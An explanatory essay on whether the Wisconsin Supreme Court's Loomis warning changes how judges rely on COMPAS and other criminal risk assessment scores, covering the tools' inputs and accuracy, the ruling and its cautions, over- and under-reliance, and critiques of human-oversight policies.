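# Do warnings about the limits of risk assessment tools change how judges rely on them?

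## Risk scores in court and what it means to rely on them

A risk assessment tool is a checklist or statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, be arrested again or miss a court date. In many US courts, a judge sees the tool's output, the risk score, before deciding whether someone goes to jail. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS at sentencing, provided the scores come with a written list of the tool's limitations, known as the Loomis warning. Whether such a warning changes how judges use a score, and whether it improves that use, depends on what the score contains, how often it is right, and what it means for a judge to rely on it.

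### Where a judge meets a score

Courts first use risk scores at bail, when a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. More than ten million people a year enter US jails after an arrest, and the judge usually has a few minutes for the first decision, according to *The empirical case for pretrial risk assessment instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a US project that helps courts adopt risk assessment tools, says that a judge choosing between release and detention may legally weigh only whether the person will come back to court and whether police will arrest them again. APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023) also cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool.

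At sentencing, the forecast is one of several considerations. The judge reads a presentence report on the convicted person, and in Wisconsin the COMPAS results are attached to it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that a sentence has several purposes, only some of which concern future crime. Punishment in proportion to the offence, for instance, does not depend on a forecast.

Parole boards also use scores when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Pennsylvania's board has used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify no other working example of advanced machine learning in this field. Most tools in use are older and simpler, and add up weighted points for a handful of facts about a person.

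### What goes into COMPAS and the PSA

COMPAS comes from Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. It draws on the defendant's criminal file and on an interview, which supplies facts missing from the file. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) explains that the scale for missed court dates, for example, combines past failures to appear with unstable housing. The company has released little about how the software weighs its inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is close to a weighted sum.

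The judge sees a chart with three bars, which show the risk of pretrial misconduct, of any new offence and of a violent one, each on a scale from one to ten. These numbers are ranks, but they are easy to misread as probabilities. The software compares the person with a "norm group", a reference population of offenders, and reports which tenth of that group they fall into. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the example of a score of 4, which means that 60 percent of the group looks riskier and 30 percent looks less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 typically count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency chooses its own norm group, so the same person could get a different score elsewhere. The guide sums up the crudest reading of the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", and a judge with no training in the tool may not understand much more than that.

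The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US jurisdictions use at bail hearings, is more open. Its developer, a philanthropic foundation, built it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). It uses nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest
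- prior misdemeanor convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

The assessment does not include an interview. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers found that interview questions did not improve the predictions.

Each factor carries a published number of points. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a violence flag that is either present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the result for every factor next to the scores and forbids combining the scores into one. Each jurisdiction must also write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*.

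The matrix gives a bail judge a recommendation, so researchers can count overrides, which are decisions that depart from it. A Wisconsin judge at sentencing sees three bars showing risk scores, but no recommended sentence. Researchers there have to work out how much a score changed the prison term, which is much harder than counting overrides.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, 0.7 means the tool ranks such a pair correctly seven times out of ten, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Their figures come from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk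 assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which systematically reviewed 11 studies and judged this level of accuracy acceptable.

In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in 16 independent studies of more than 500 people each. They rated 14 of the 16 as having a high risk of bias. Studies that were small or co-written by a tool's developers tended to overstate performance.

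AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool could have a high AUC and still put everyone's risk at double its true level. Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates of reoffending, would reveal this error, but only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected reported it. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

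New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services published accuracy figures for the version of COMPAS that the state's probation service uses. It found an AUC of 0.71 and rearrest rates of 16.9 percent for people scored low, 32.7 percent for medium and 53.8 percent for high. Rearrest rates rose with each risk level, but nearly half of the people labelled high risk had no new arrest, and about one in six of those labelled low risk did.

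The share of correct predictions is easier to grasp than AUC, but it can mislead when the outcome is rare. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would have any new arrest about 65 percent of the time, and whether they would have a new violent arrest 89 percent of the time. Only 11 percent of those defendants had a new violent arrest, so predicting that none of them would have one would also have been correct 89 percent of the time.

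An accuracy of 65 percent is not impressive, but a judge who sets the score aside has to rely on something else. Lin and colleagues showed lay people short descriptions of the same Broward defendants and gave them no feedback on their answers. They were 62 percent accurate at predicting any arrest and 60 percent accurate at predicting a violent one. They were also given clean, relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find the useful ones in a thick file. Comparisons with real judges are harder to make, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results as mixed.

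### What a warning could change

A warning might change a judge's estimate of the risk, the judge's confidence in that estimate, or the decision, and it can change one without changing the others. Suppose a judge sees a high score and puts the chance of a new offence at 60 percent. After reading a warning, the judge might lower the estimate to 50 percent, or keep it but trust it less and ask the lawyers for more information. If this judge detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 40 percent, the defendant could go to jail in either case.

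A judge's decision can also change while the risk estimate stays the same. How much risk justifies detention is a question of values, so a warning that reminds a judge what is at stake for the defendant could raise the level of risk the judge requires without changing the estimate. At sentencing, the decision depends even less closely on the estimate, because punishment and deterrence also count.

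Much of the experimental evidence is about predictions. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend and separately rated their confidence, but never decided on bail. Even if an experiment like this found that a warning left predictions unchanged, the warning could still affect the sentences judges give.

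### Reliance in 50 real cases

Reliance is how far a person's decision moves towards the tool's advice from what they would have decided without it. Agreement with the tool is not enough to show reliance, because a judge might have made the same decision alone.

The 50 Broward County cases that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used show why how much people rely on a tool matters less than which cases they rely on it in. The tool is a simple statistical model that they trained on the county's records, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. They report in the text that it predicted 18 reoffenders, but their case-by-case list contains 16. The figures below use the list.

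| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted a new offence | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Tool predicted no new offence | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The tool was right in 34 of 50 cases, or 68 percent. In 12 of its 16 errors, it predicted that a person would not reoffend, but they did.

Appropriate reliance means following the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice. For example, the tool predicted that a 20-year-old man with no record, charged with carrying a concealed weapon, would reoffend, but he did not. A judge who followed that prediction would be over-relying on the tool. Over-reliance can also favour the defendant. The tool predicted that a 63-year-old man with no record, charged with battery, would not reoffend, but he did. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, such as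 the tool's prediction that a 26-year-old man with seven prior convictions, charged with assault with a deadly weapon, would reoffend, which he did.

Three hypothetical people each work through all 50 cases. The first follows the tool every time and gets 34 right. The second rejects ten of its recommendations at random. About seven of those ten were correct, so this person gets about 30 right. The third also rejects ten, but picks them from the 16 that were wrong, and gets 44 right.

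The second and third people followed the tool equally often, in 40 cases out of 50. A study that only counts how often people follow advice would give them the same result, although one did worse than the tool and the other did much better. If someone rejects *k* recommendations and a share *q* of them was wrong, the number of right answers changes by *k*(2*q* − 1). Rejecting advice therefore increases the number of right answers only when more than half of the rejected advice was wrong. Only 32 percent of this tool's advice was wrong, so rejecting it at random would, on average, lower the number of right answers. A warning that makes people follow the tool less often, without helping them see where it fails, can therefore make their decisions worse.

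This arithmetic gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a court may consider one worse than the other. Someone who ignored all 16 predictions of a new offence would spare four people a false alarm but miss 12 more reoffenders, for a poor total of 26 right answers. That policy would still be better for anyone who thinks jailing a harmless person is more than three times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends.

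### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these counts need ground truth, meaning a record of what happened later. Court records show whether police rearrest a defendant who was released before trial, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. For defendants who went to jail, the Broward data instead record new offences in the two years after release, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call an imperfect proxy. Some of the 24 "reoffenders" in the table may be people who would not have offended on bail, and some of the people counted as not reoffending might have done so on bail.

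Validation studies also lack outcomes for people who were kept in jail. The three COMPAS studies in the review by Fazel and colleagues followed probationers, parolees and men who had left assessment and treatment centres, all of whom had already been released. One remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have reoffended at the same rate as released defendants with the same record. That assumption fails if judges jail people for reasons missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. A better method uses courts that assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges jail, and those defendants' outcomes supply some of the missing data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, researchers can only simulate outcomes under a range of assumptions.

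Arrest is a rough measure of crime. Many offences never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on how many officers a place has and where they patrol.

Judges face the same gap. They may learn that releasing a defendant was a mistake if that person comes back on a new charge, but they never find out when they have jailed someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

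## The Wisconsin ruling and the case for a warning

In 2013 Eric Loomis came before a judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, over a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said he had driven the car during the shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, which together carried up to seventeen and a half years in prison. The other three became "read-in" charges, which prosecutors dropped but the judge could still count against him at sentencing.

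The judge ordered a presentence report, which arrived with COMPAS results attached. Loomis scored high on all three bars of the chart.

### The caution already in the presentence report

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections had put its own caution in the report three years before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin required one. The caution, quoted in paragraph 17 of the court's opinion, was that the scores are not meant to settle how harsh a sentence should be or whether someone goes to jail or prison. The report also explained that the scores concern people with a similar history of offending, which is close to one of the cautions the court later required.

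At the hearing, the prosecutor still described the high scores as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as someone "at high risk to the community". The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" (paragraph 19 of the opinion). Loomis received six years of confinement, followed by five years of supervision in the community.

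The judge had a written caution against using the score to decide on incarceration, but still named the score among the reasons for refusing probation. This gives some reason to doubt that a warning will change how judges use scores.

The judge later gave a different account of how much the score had mattered. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge replied that without the COMPAS report "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and that the score had only corroborated what the other facts suggested. This may be true, since Loomis had a long record and his own lawyer accepted that he would not have objected to the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was defending a sentence under challenge, and having already seen the scores, could not decide the case again without them. A score that only corroborates a judge's first impression may still affect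 the sentence, because it may stop the judge from questioning that impression.

One case cannot show whether the caution had any effect, because the judge might have relied on the score even more heavily without it. The department's caution also dealt mainly with how to use the scores and, unlike the later warning, raised no doubts about their accuracy.

### Loomis's three arguments

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals had already approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Samsa* (2015). It called COMPAS "merely one tool available to a court" and said judges could accept some parts of an assessment and reject others. Nobody in that case argued that COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. Loomis made that argument, and the Court of Appeals sent the question to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin.

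Loomis first argued that he could not check the score. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. Loomis compared his position to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. The court found the comparison imperfect, because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report included 21 questions about his past, with answers that recorded twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. However, he could not check how much weight the software gave to each answer, so he could not have detected an error in the weighting.

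Loomis's second argument was that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence because the tool describes groups. His expert witness, David Thompson, compared it to how insurers sort drivers into risk groups. Thompson pointed out that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but held that a score considered alongside other facts helps a judge reach an individual sentence because it adds information.

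Loomis's third argument was that COMPAS might treat being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the tool assesses men and women the same way and then compares each person with a norm group of their own gender. The court did not settle how the software works. It held that considering gender makes the predictions more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. The court did not decide whether this use of gender violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the usual basis for challenging a rule that treats men and women differently, because Loomis had not brought that claim.

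### What the warning contains

The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence, but it set conditions for future use of COMPAS at sentencing. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now include a written notice that lists three limits on how judges may use the scores and five cautions about the tool. The right-hand column gives the paragraphs of the opinion that set out or explain each limit and caution.

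| What the notice must tell the judge | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Limit: scores may not determine whether someone is incarcerated | 93, 98 |
| Limit: scores may not determine how severe the sentence is | 93, 97, 98 |
| Limit: scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community | 94, 98 |
| Caution: the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores | 51–56, 66, 100 |
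| Caution: scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual | 69, 74, 100 |
| Caution: some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk | 62–63, 66, 100 |
| Caution: COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and new norms | 58, 64, 66, 100 |
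| Caution: the developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | 13, 41, 100 |

A judge can learn from the caution about trade secrecy why nobody in the courtroom can explain how the software reached a particular score, but not whether the score is more likely to be too high or too low. The caution also does not refer the judge to the questions and answers behind the score, which both sides can check.

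An example elsewhere in the court's opinion makes the caution about groups easier to understand. According to the Department of Corrections, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has often failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence on record. A judge who knows this can look at the defendant's record and decide whether the violence score deserves much weight. The required text gives the general caution without this example. It also leaves out how often people in the high-risk group reoffend, which a judge would need to know to turn a group score into an estimate.

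*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, described the court's conditions as warning labels for the scores. The caution about race rests partly on ProPublica's own analysis of Broward County defendants, published on May 23, 2016, seven weeks after oral argument and seven weeks before the ruling. The analysis found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The court described both findings and the dispute, but the caution mentions only the possible overrating of minority offenders, so it gives a judge no reason to doubt a white defendant's low score. It is also unclear what a judge should do about a black defendant's high score, because the caution does not give the size of any error, and marking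 down scores according to race would conflict with the defendant's right not to be sentenced on the basis of race.

The caution about the national sample omits the results of several studies that had tested COMPAS outside Wisconsin. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found that the scale for general reoffending reached an AUC of 0.70, a conventional standard of accuracy, but the violence scale fell short. It would help a judge who sees the scores as three bars of the same size to know that one deserves less trust than another. In a footnote, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted a review cited by the state, in which COMPAS's predictive validity ranged from an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.73.

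The last caution, about the tool's original purpose, matters because a judge, unlike a parole officer, must also decide how much punishment the crime deserves. It has little to do with accuracy, since a forecast of rearrest could be just as accurate when a judge uses it as when a parole officer does.

None of the five cautions contains a number. The court explained in another footnote that it was "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of the research. It reported that researchers had raised questions about COMPAS, but did not say which side was right or how much a judge should discount the score.

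### What a judge may do with a score

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that a judge may use a score to send a low-risk person somewhere other than prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or to set the terms of probation and supervision, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring (paragraph 88). The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence (paragraph 99).

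The permitted uses are hard to separate from the limits. Diverting a low-risk person from prison is a decision about incarceration, and judges may not use the score to determine that. Finding that someone cannot live safely in the community is also such a decision, since that person will probably go to prison. Loomis's judge used the score as one reason for ruling out probation, and the court found no violation because other reasons also supported that decision.

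The effect of the ruling depends heavily on the word "determinative", which the court did not define. On a strict reading, a factor is determinative if the decision would have been different without it, so a judge could consider a score only when it made no difference to the sentence. On a looser reading, which fits the rest of the opinion better, the score may count as long as the judge has other good reasons for the sentence. But the same facts can support many sentences. Loomis's two convictions allowed up to seventeen and a half years, and his record and the seriousness of the crime could have supported four years of confinement as well as six. Under the looser reading, a score could add two years to a sentence while the judge truthfully cited independent reasons for the total.

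The Wisconsin Department of Corrections has described the boundary in different ways. In an undated fact sheet for its staff, *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, it wrote that COMPAS should not be the "sole or deciding factor" at sentencing, which leaves room for the score to play a part. Its undated slides, *COMPAS*, state that the tool is not an "In/Out Decision Tool", meaning a tool for choosing between custody and the community. The second description would be easier for judges to follow, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's permission to use scores for diverting people from prison.

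### Two justices on relying and understanding

No justice dissented, but two wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS, meaning observe the score and weigh it with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it for the sentence. Researchers use "reliance" more broadly. In an experiment, a score that added three months to a six-year sentence would count as reliance, but under Roggensack's definition it might count only as consideration.

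Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required any judge who considers COMPAS to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. Under the majority's rule, a judge must name the other factors behind the sentence but need not mention the cautions. Abrahamson's requirement would at least have shown whether the judge had read them and what the judge thought of them. She acknowledged that trial judges are short of time but said that explaining a sentence has always been part of their job.

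Abrahamson also wrote that the Supreme Court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem" in the case. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how the software works and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to submit a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without giving a reason, over her dissent. She thought the refusal was a mistake. The court could have taken Northpointe's obvious financial interest into account, and the majority cited the company's publications anyway. Trial judges therefore have to weigh the scores using a warning from justices who, by her account, had not been able to find out how the scores work.

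### The court's case for informing judges

The best argument for the warning is that if the court had banned COMPAS from sentencing, judges would still have had to estimate risk, but with less information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had already told judges in *State v. Gallion* (2004) to be wary of conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment. In Loomis it observed that decisions about treatment and the length of supervision had often come down to "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". With a ban, judges would also have lost a way to identify low-risk people who could safely stay out of prison, where contact with higher-risk prisoners may make them more likely to reoffend.

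At a trial, rules of evidence can keep unreliable science out of the courtroom, but those rules do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. The judge has to decide which risk scores are reliable, and can hardly allow for a weakness that nobody has mentioned. The court quoted the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who had written that officials are "likely to misuse" risk assessment tools unless they are fully aware of the limits.

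A warning also leaves the judge free to treat each case differently. The Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with a COMPAS score in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not consider. The court wanted judges to use the same discretion. A fixed rule could not easily allow for such discretion. Subtracting two points from every score, for example, would lower the accurate scores along with the inflated ones. An informed judge could keep the accurate scores and reject the others, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

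The judge's duty to explain what else supports the sentence offers some protection against the judge's mistakes. A defendant can see whether the sentence would stand without the score, and an appeal court can review the explanation. The warning can also improve over time, because the court described its cautions as those "identified in the present moment" and said they should change as new evidence arrives.

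This argument is reasonable, and it can hold even if judges are imperfect. But it depends on the cautions changing how much weight judges give a score, preferably by reducing the weight of inaccurate scores more than accurate ones. The court predicted that the information "will enable courts to better assess" the accuracy of an assessment and the weight it deserves, but it cited no test of this. Legal scholars soon disputed the prediction.

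The court assumed a lot when it held that Loomis's judge "was aware of the limitations" because the Department of Corrections had printed them in the presentence report. The printed caution shows that the judge had the chance to read it, but not whether the judge remembered it at the hearing or gave the score less weight as a result. The judge's remarks about probation are the only direct evidence from the day of sentencing, and they do not mention the caution.

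### Appeals after the ruling

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, and the Court declined in June 2017. Declining to review a case does not endorse the ruling or set a precedent, so the Wisconsin decision remains the law in that state and other states can decide the question differently.

Loomis's own case was the first with a missing warning. The presentence report had the department's caution about use, but the five new cautions did not exist yet, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin acknowledged that the judge had been unaware of them. It upheld the sentence because the judge had said that the score made no difference. The court required the warning in every later report with a COMPAS assessment but did not specify what should happen when one is missing. If a defendant appealed on that ground, a court could likewise find the omission harmless because the judge says the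 sentence would have been the same.

A later appeal shows how little a defendant can do when the judge does not mention the score. In *State v. Fredrick Joseph Baier* (2021), decided by the Wisconsin Court of Appeals, a man convicted of two sexual offences challenged his presentence report, partly because its writer had considered COMPAS, which he argued does not accurately predict sexual reoffending. To win a new sentencing hearing, he had to show both that the information was inaccurate and that the judge had "actually relied" on it. If he had shown both, the state would have had to prove that the error was harmless.

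He did not get that far, because the judge had not mentioned COMPAS at sentencing and the Wisconsin Court of Appeals found no proof of reliance. The report also contained a score from Static-99R, a tool for sexual offences. The judge mentioned that high score only after imposing the maximum sentence on both counts, and said it was no surprise given the rest of the report. The appeal court took this to mean that the score had confirmed a conclusion the judge had already reached. The Supreme Court had interpreted the role of COMPAS in Loomis's case in much the same way.

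The decision is unpublished, so Wisconsin lawyers cannot cite it as precedent, and it does not discuss Loomis or the warning. But it exposes a weakness in relying on appeal courts to check how judges use scores. An appeal court can uphold a sentence when the judge described the score as confirmation, because the other reasons were enough, and also when the judge read the score and said nothing about it, because there is no sign of reliance. The score may have influenced the judge either way. A judge who wants to avoid a successful appeal therefore has a reason to say as little as possible about COMPAS, although Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss it openly.

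### Changes to the tool and the warning

One of the court's cautions was already out of date for new assessments when the court issued it. In *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a memo to staff dated January 15, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections announced that it would stop using Northpointe's national norm groups on January 25. Those groups consisted of people from New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California. The department built new norm groups from Wisconsin alone, using more than 250,000 assessments that it and its county partners had completed over four years. The main new group had 76,776 assessments, 60,817 of men and 15,959 of women, and the software would compare people only with others of their own gender.

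The change did not apply to earlier assessments, so the court was right that COMPAS had compared Loomis with a national sample. But in July 2016, almost six months after the switch, the court ordered the caution for all future reports. The required wording would have misled judges reading new assessments, which no longer compared defendants with a national sample.

The other half of that caution may well have stayed accurate. New norms change how a person ranks, but they do not show whether people with high scores reoffend more often than people with low ones. Only a validation study can show that, by following people after their assessment and comparing their scores with whether they reoffended. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections wrote that the new norms would increase validity, but the memo does not describe a validation study.

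The court said in paragraph 101 that the warning "should be regularly updated", and that if someone completes a Wisconsin validation study, the warning should drop the relevant caution or explain the results. It did not name anyone to make these updates or set a date for a review. An outdated warning can make judges distrust a tool whose faults the developer has fixed, and it can leave them unaware of faults that researchers found later.

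Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. In its reentry report for fiscal year 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections wrote that it assesses people with the tool from intake onwards and that the results influence their programmes and supervision. The department's undated web page, *COMPAS*, describes the tool as informing decisions from arrest to final discharge. The page does not mention the court's warning or a Wisconsin validation study, and it is unclear whether the wording the department gives judges has changed since 2016.

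## Two objections: too weak, or aimed at the wrong error

The Wisconsin warning has two groups of critics. Legal scholars expect judges to keep trusting COMPAS scores despite it. Economists who compare judges with algorithms think judges often reject good forecasts, so a warning that makes judges rely less on the scores could make their decisions worse.

Both objections concern how much weight a judge gives the score. Suppose a judge who has read the file puts the chance of a new offence at 40 percent, while the reoffending rate among people with the same score suggests 60 percent. The judge's final estimate is 40 + 20*w* percent, where *w* runs from 0 (ignore the score) to 1 (adopt it). The best value of *w* depends on how accurate the score is compared with the judge. The legal critics expect *w* to stay too high after a warning, while the economists' work suggests that it may already be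 too low before one.

### What the warning leaves judges unable to do

*State v. Loomis* (2017), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warning was "unlikely to create meaningful judicial skepticism". It objected first that the warning doesn't show how serious the problems are. Judges learn that some studies "have raised questions" about the scores of minority offenders, but not which studies, or what they found. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, a figure that would at least have shown judges that the reported problem was large.

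The warning gives judges a reason to lower *w* in the calculation above, but a judge who lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 complies as well as one who lowers it to 0. The comment accepts that some judges might discount the scores too much and so fail to identify low-risk offenders. But it argues that judges cannot calibrate the discount at all without knowing how strong the criticisms are.

Judges may also be unable to work out for themselves how much to discount a score. The comment notes that the formula's secrecy has made independent studies difficult and therefore rare. It argues that judges' limited understanding is a larger problem, because if the justices struggled with COMPAS, as Justice Abrahamson admitted, a trial judge with far less help is unlikely to do better. However, a judge can use a score sensibly without knowing the formula. Rearrest rates for each score level, like those New York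 published, would help more than the formula would. The lack of such figures for Wisconsin is a more serious gap than the secrecy, and it is easier to fill.

The comment's last reason is that judges are under pressure to use the scores. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, endorses sentencing based on this kind of evidence, and some states require it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted in a survey of state laws that Kentucky judges, for example, must consider risk assessment results. A judge could reasonably conclude that a tool with so much official support must be reliable, despite the attached notice.

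Psychology adds to the pressure, because people tend to give more weight to expert-looking statistics than to other evidence, such as an offender's own account, and they rarely defy an algorithm's recommendation. They also tend to anchor, basing a judgement on whatever figure is at hand, even a poor one. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, a judge who sees a higher score than expected may lengthen the sentence without realising the score was the reason. This is a particular problem for warnings, because judges cannot correct for an influence they do not notice.

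These predictions come from general research on judgement, not from a test of the warning. If judges cannot tell how much to discount a score, some will discount it too much. Only the pressures and the anchoring give a reason to expect too little discounting overall. The comment concluded that courts should exclude tools with secret methods, or limit the use of risk scores until there are more studies.

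### A choice between two errors

Another gap concerns the errors that follow from using a score. Anyone who jails people above a certain score must accept some mix of jailing people who would not have reoffended and releasing people who do, and the mix depends on the cutoff. The table uses a sample of 1,440 defendants from the Broward County records that ProPublica published. Within two years, 514 of them reoffended and 926 did not.

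| If judges had jailed | Jailed but would not have reoffended | Released but reoffended | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone scoring 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 790 |
| everyone scoring 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 926 |
| nobody | 0 | 514 | 926 |

With a cutoff of 4, judges would jail about eight harmless people for every reoffender they missed. Most defendants are fairly low risk, so a low cutoff catches many more harmless people than dangerous ones. Even with a cutoff of 7, judges would make no more correct decisions than if they released everyone. They would make the most correct decisions with a cutoff of 9, near the top of the scale.

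A legislature might decide that protecting victims is worth jailing many harmless people. But legislators have not made that decision about COMPAS, and a judge looking at the chart cannot tell that such a decision is needed. The Loomis warning does not help, because it is a general caution about accuracy and does not specify which error is more common at each score.

The table does not show that COMPAS itself always favours jail. The tool does not set a cutoff, and a score of 4 normally counts as low risk. If a judge jailed only people labelled high risk, with scores of 8 to 10, the reoffenders released would outnumber the harmless people jailed. The table also shows what would happen if judges decided on the score alone, which the Wisconsin ruling forbids at sentencing. Judges still have to choose between the two errors without knowing how much reducing one would increase the other.

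Courts would still face this choice with better software. A neural network trained on the Broward records to correct COMPAS for maximum accuracy would release, on average, 761 of the 926 people who did not reoffend and 313 of the 514 who did. Some courts would find the second number unacceptable, even though the network is more accurate than any row of the table.

### Oversight that makes a flawed tool look safe

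A weak warning might do more harm than no warning. Green (2022) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments use the promise of human oversight to justify tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

Green searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, read academic and press coverage of AI regulation, and looked up the documents behind two controversial kinds of tool: criminal justice risk assessments, and a model that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. This produced 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance and ten concerned the two kinds of tool. Green then sorted them by their main principle:

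- 20 restrict decisions made by a machine alone
- 14 stress a person's discretion to depart from the tool, among them the Loomis ruling and the other nine documents on risk tools
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful"

Because the collection is not a random sample, the proportions matter less than the documents' shared assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed earlier research and found that most of it contradicts this assumption. People often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. That finding is especially relevant to the Loomis warning, which is also an instruction to be careful. There are exceptions, such as an evaluation Green cites in which Allegheny County staff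 overrode many of their tool's errors.

If people cannot check a tool's output, a rule that relies on them to do so gives false comfort and shifts blame onto them. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the companies and police leaders were responsible for putting the system into use. The Loomis warning could similarly let the state and the developer blame a judge who gives a bad score too much weight, on the grounds that the judge had the list of cautions.

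Green also argues that the Loomis ruling gives judges conflicting guidance. The court recommends the scores as useful information but also requires a list of reasons to doubt them. It lets scores inform a sentence but not determine it, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green argues that a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

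This is a fair criticism of how the court handled Loomis's own sentence, but it overstates the rule, which never required that scores make no difference. The court allowed uses that change what happens to someone, such as diverting low-risk people from prison. The conflict does arise when a judge sets the length of a prison term, because the judge may look at the score but has no clear guidance on how to use it.

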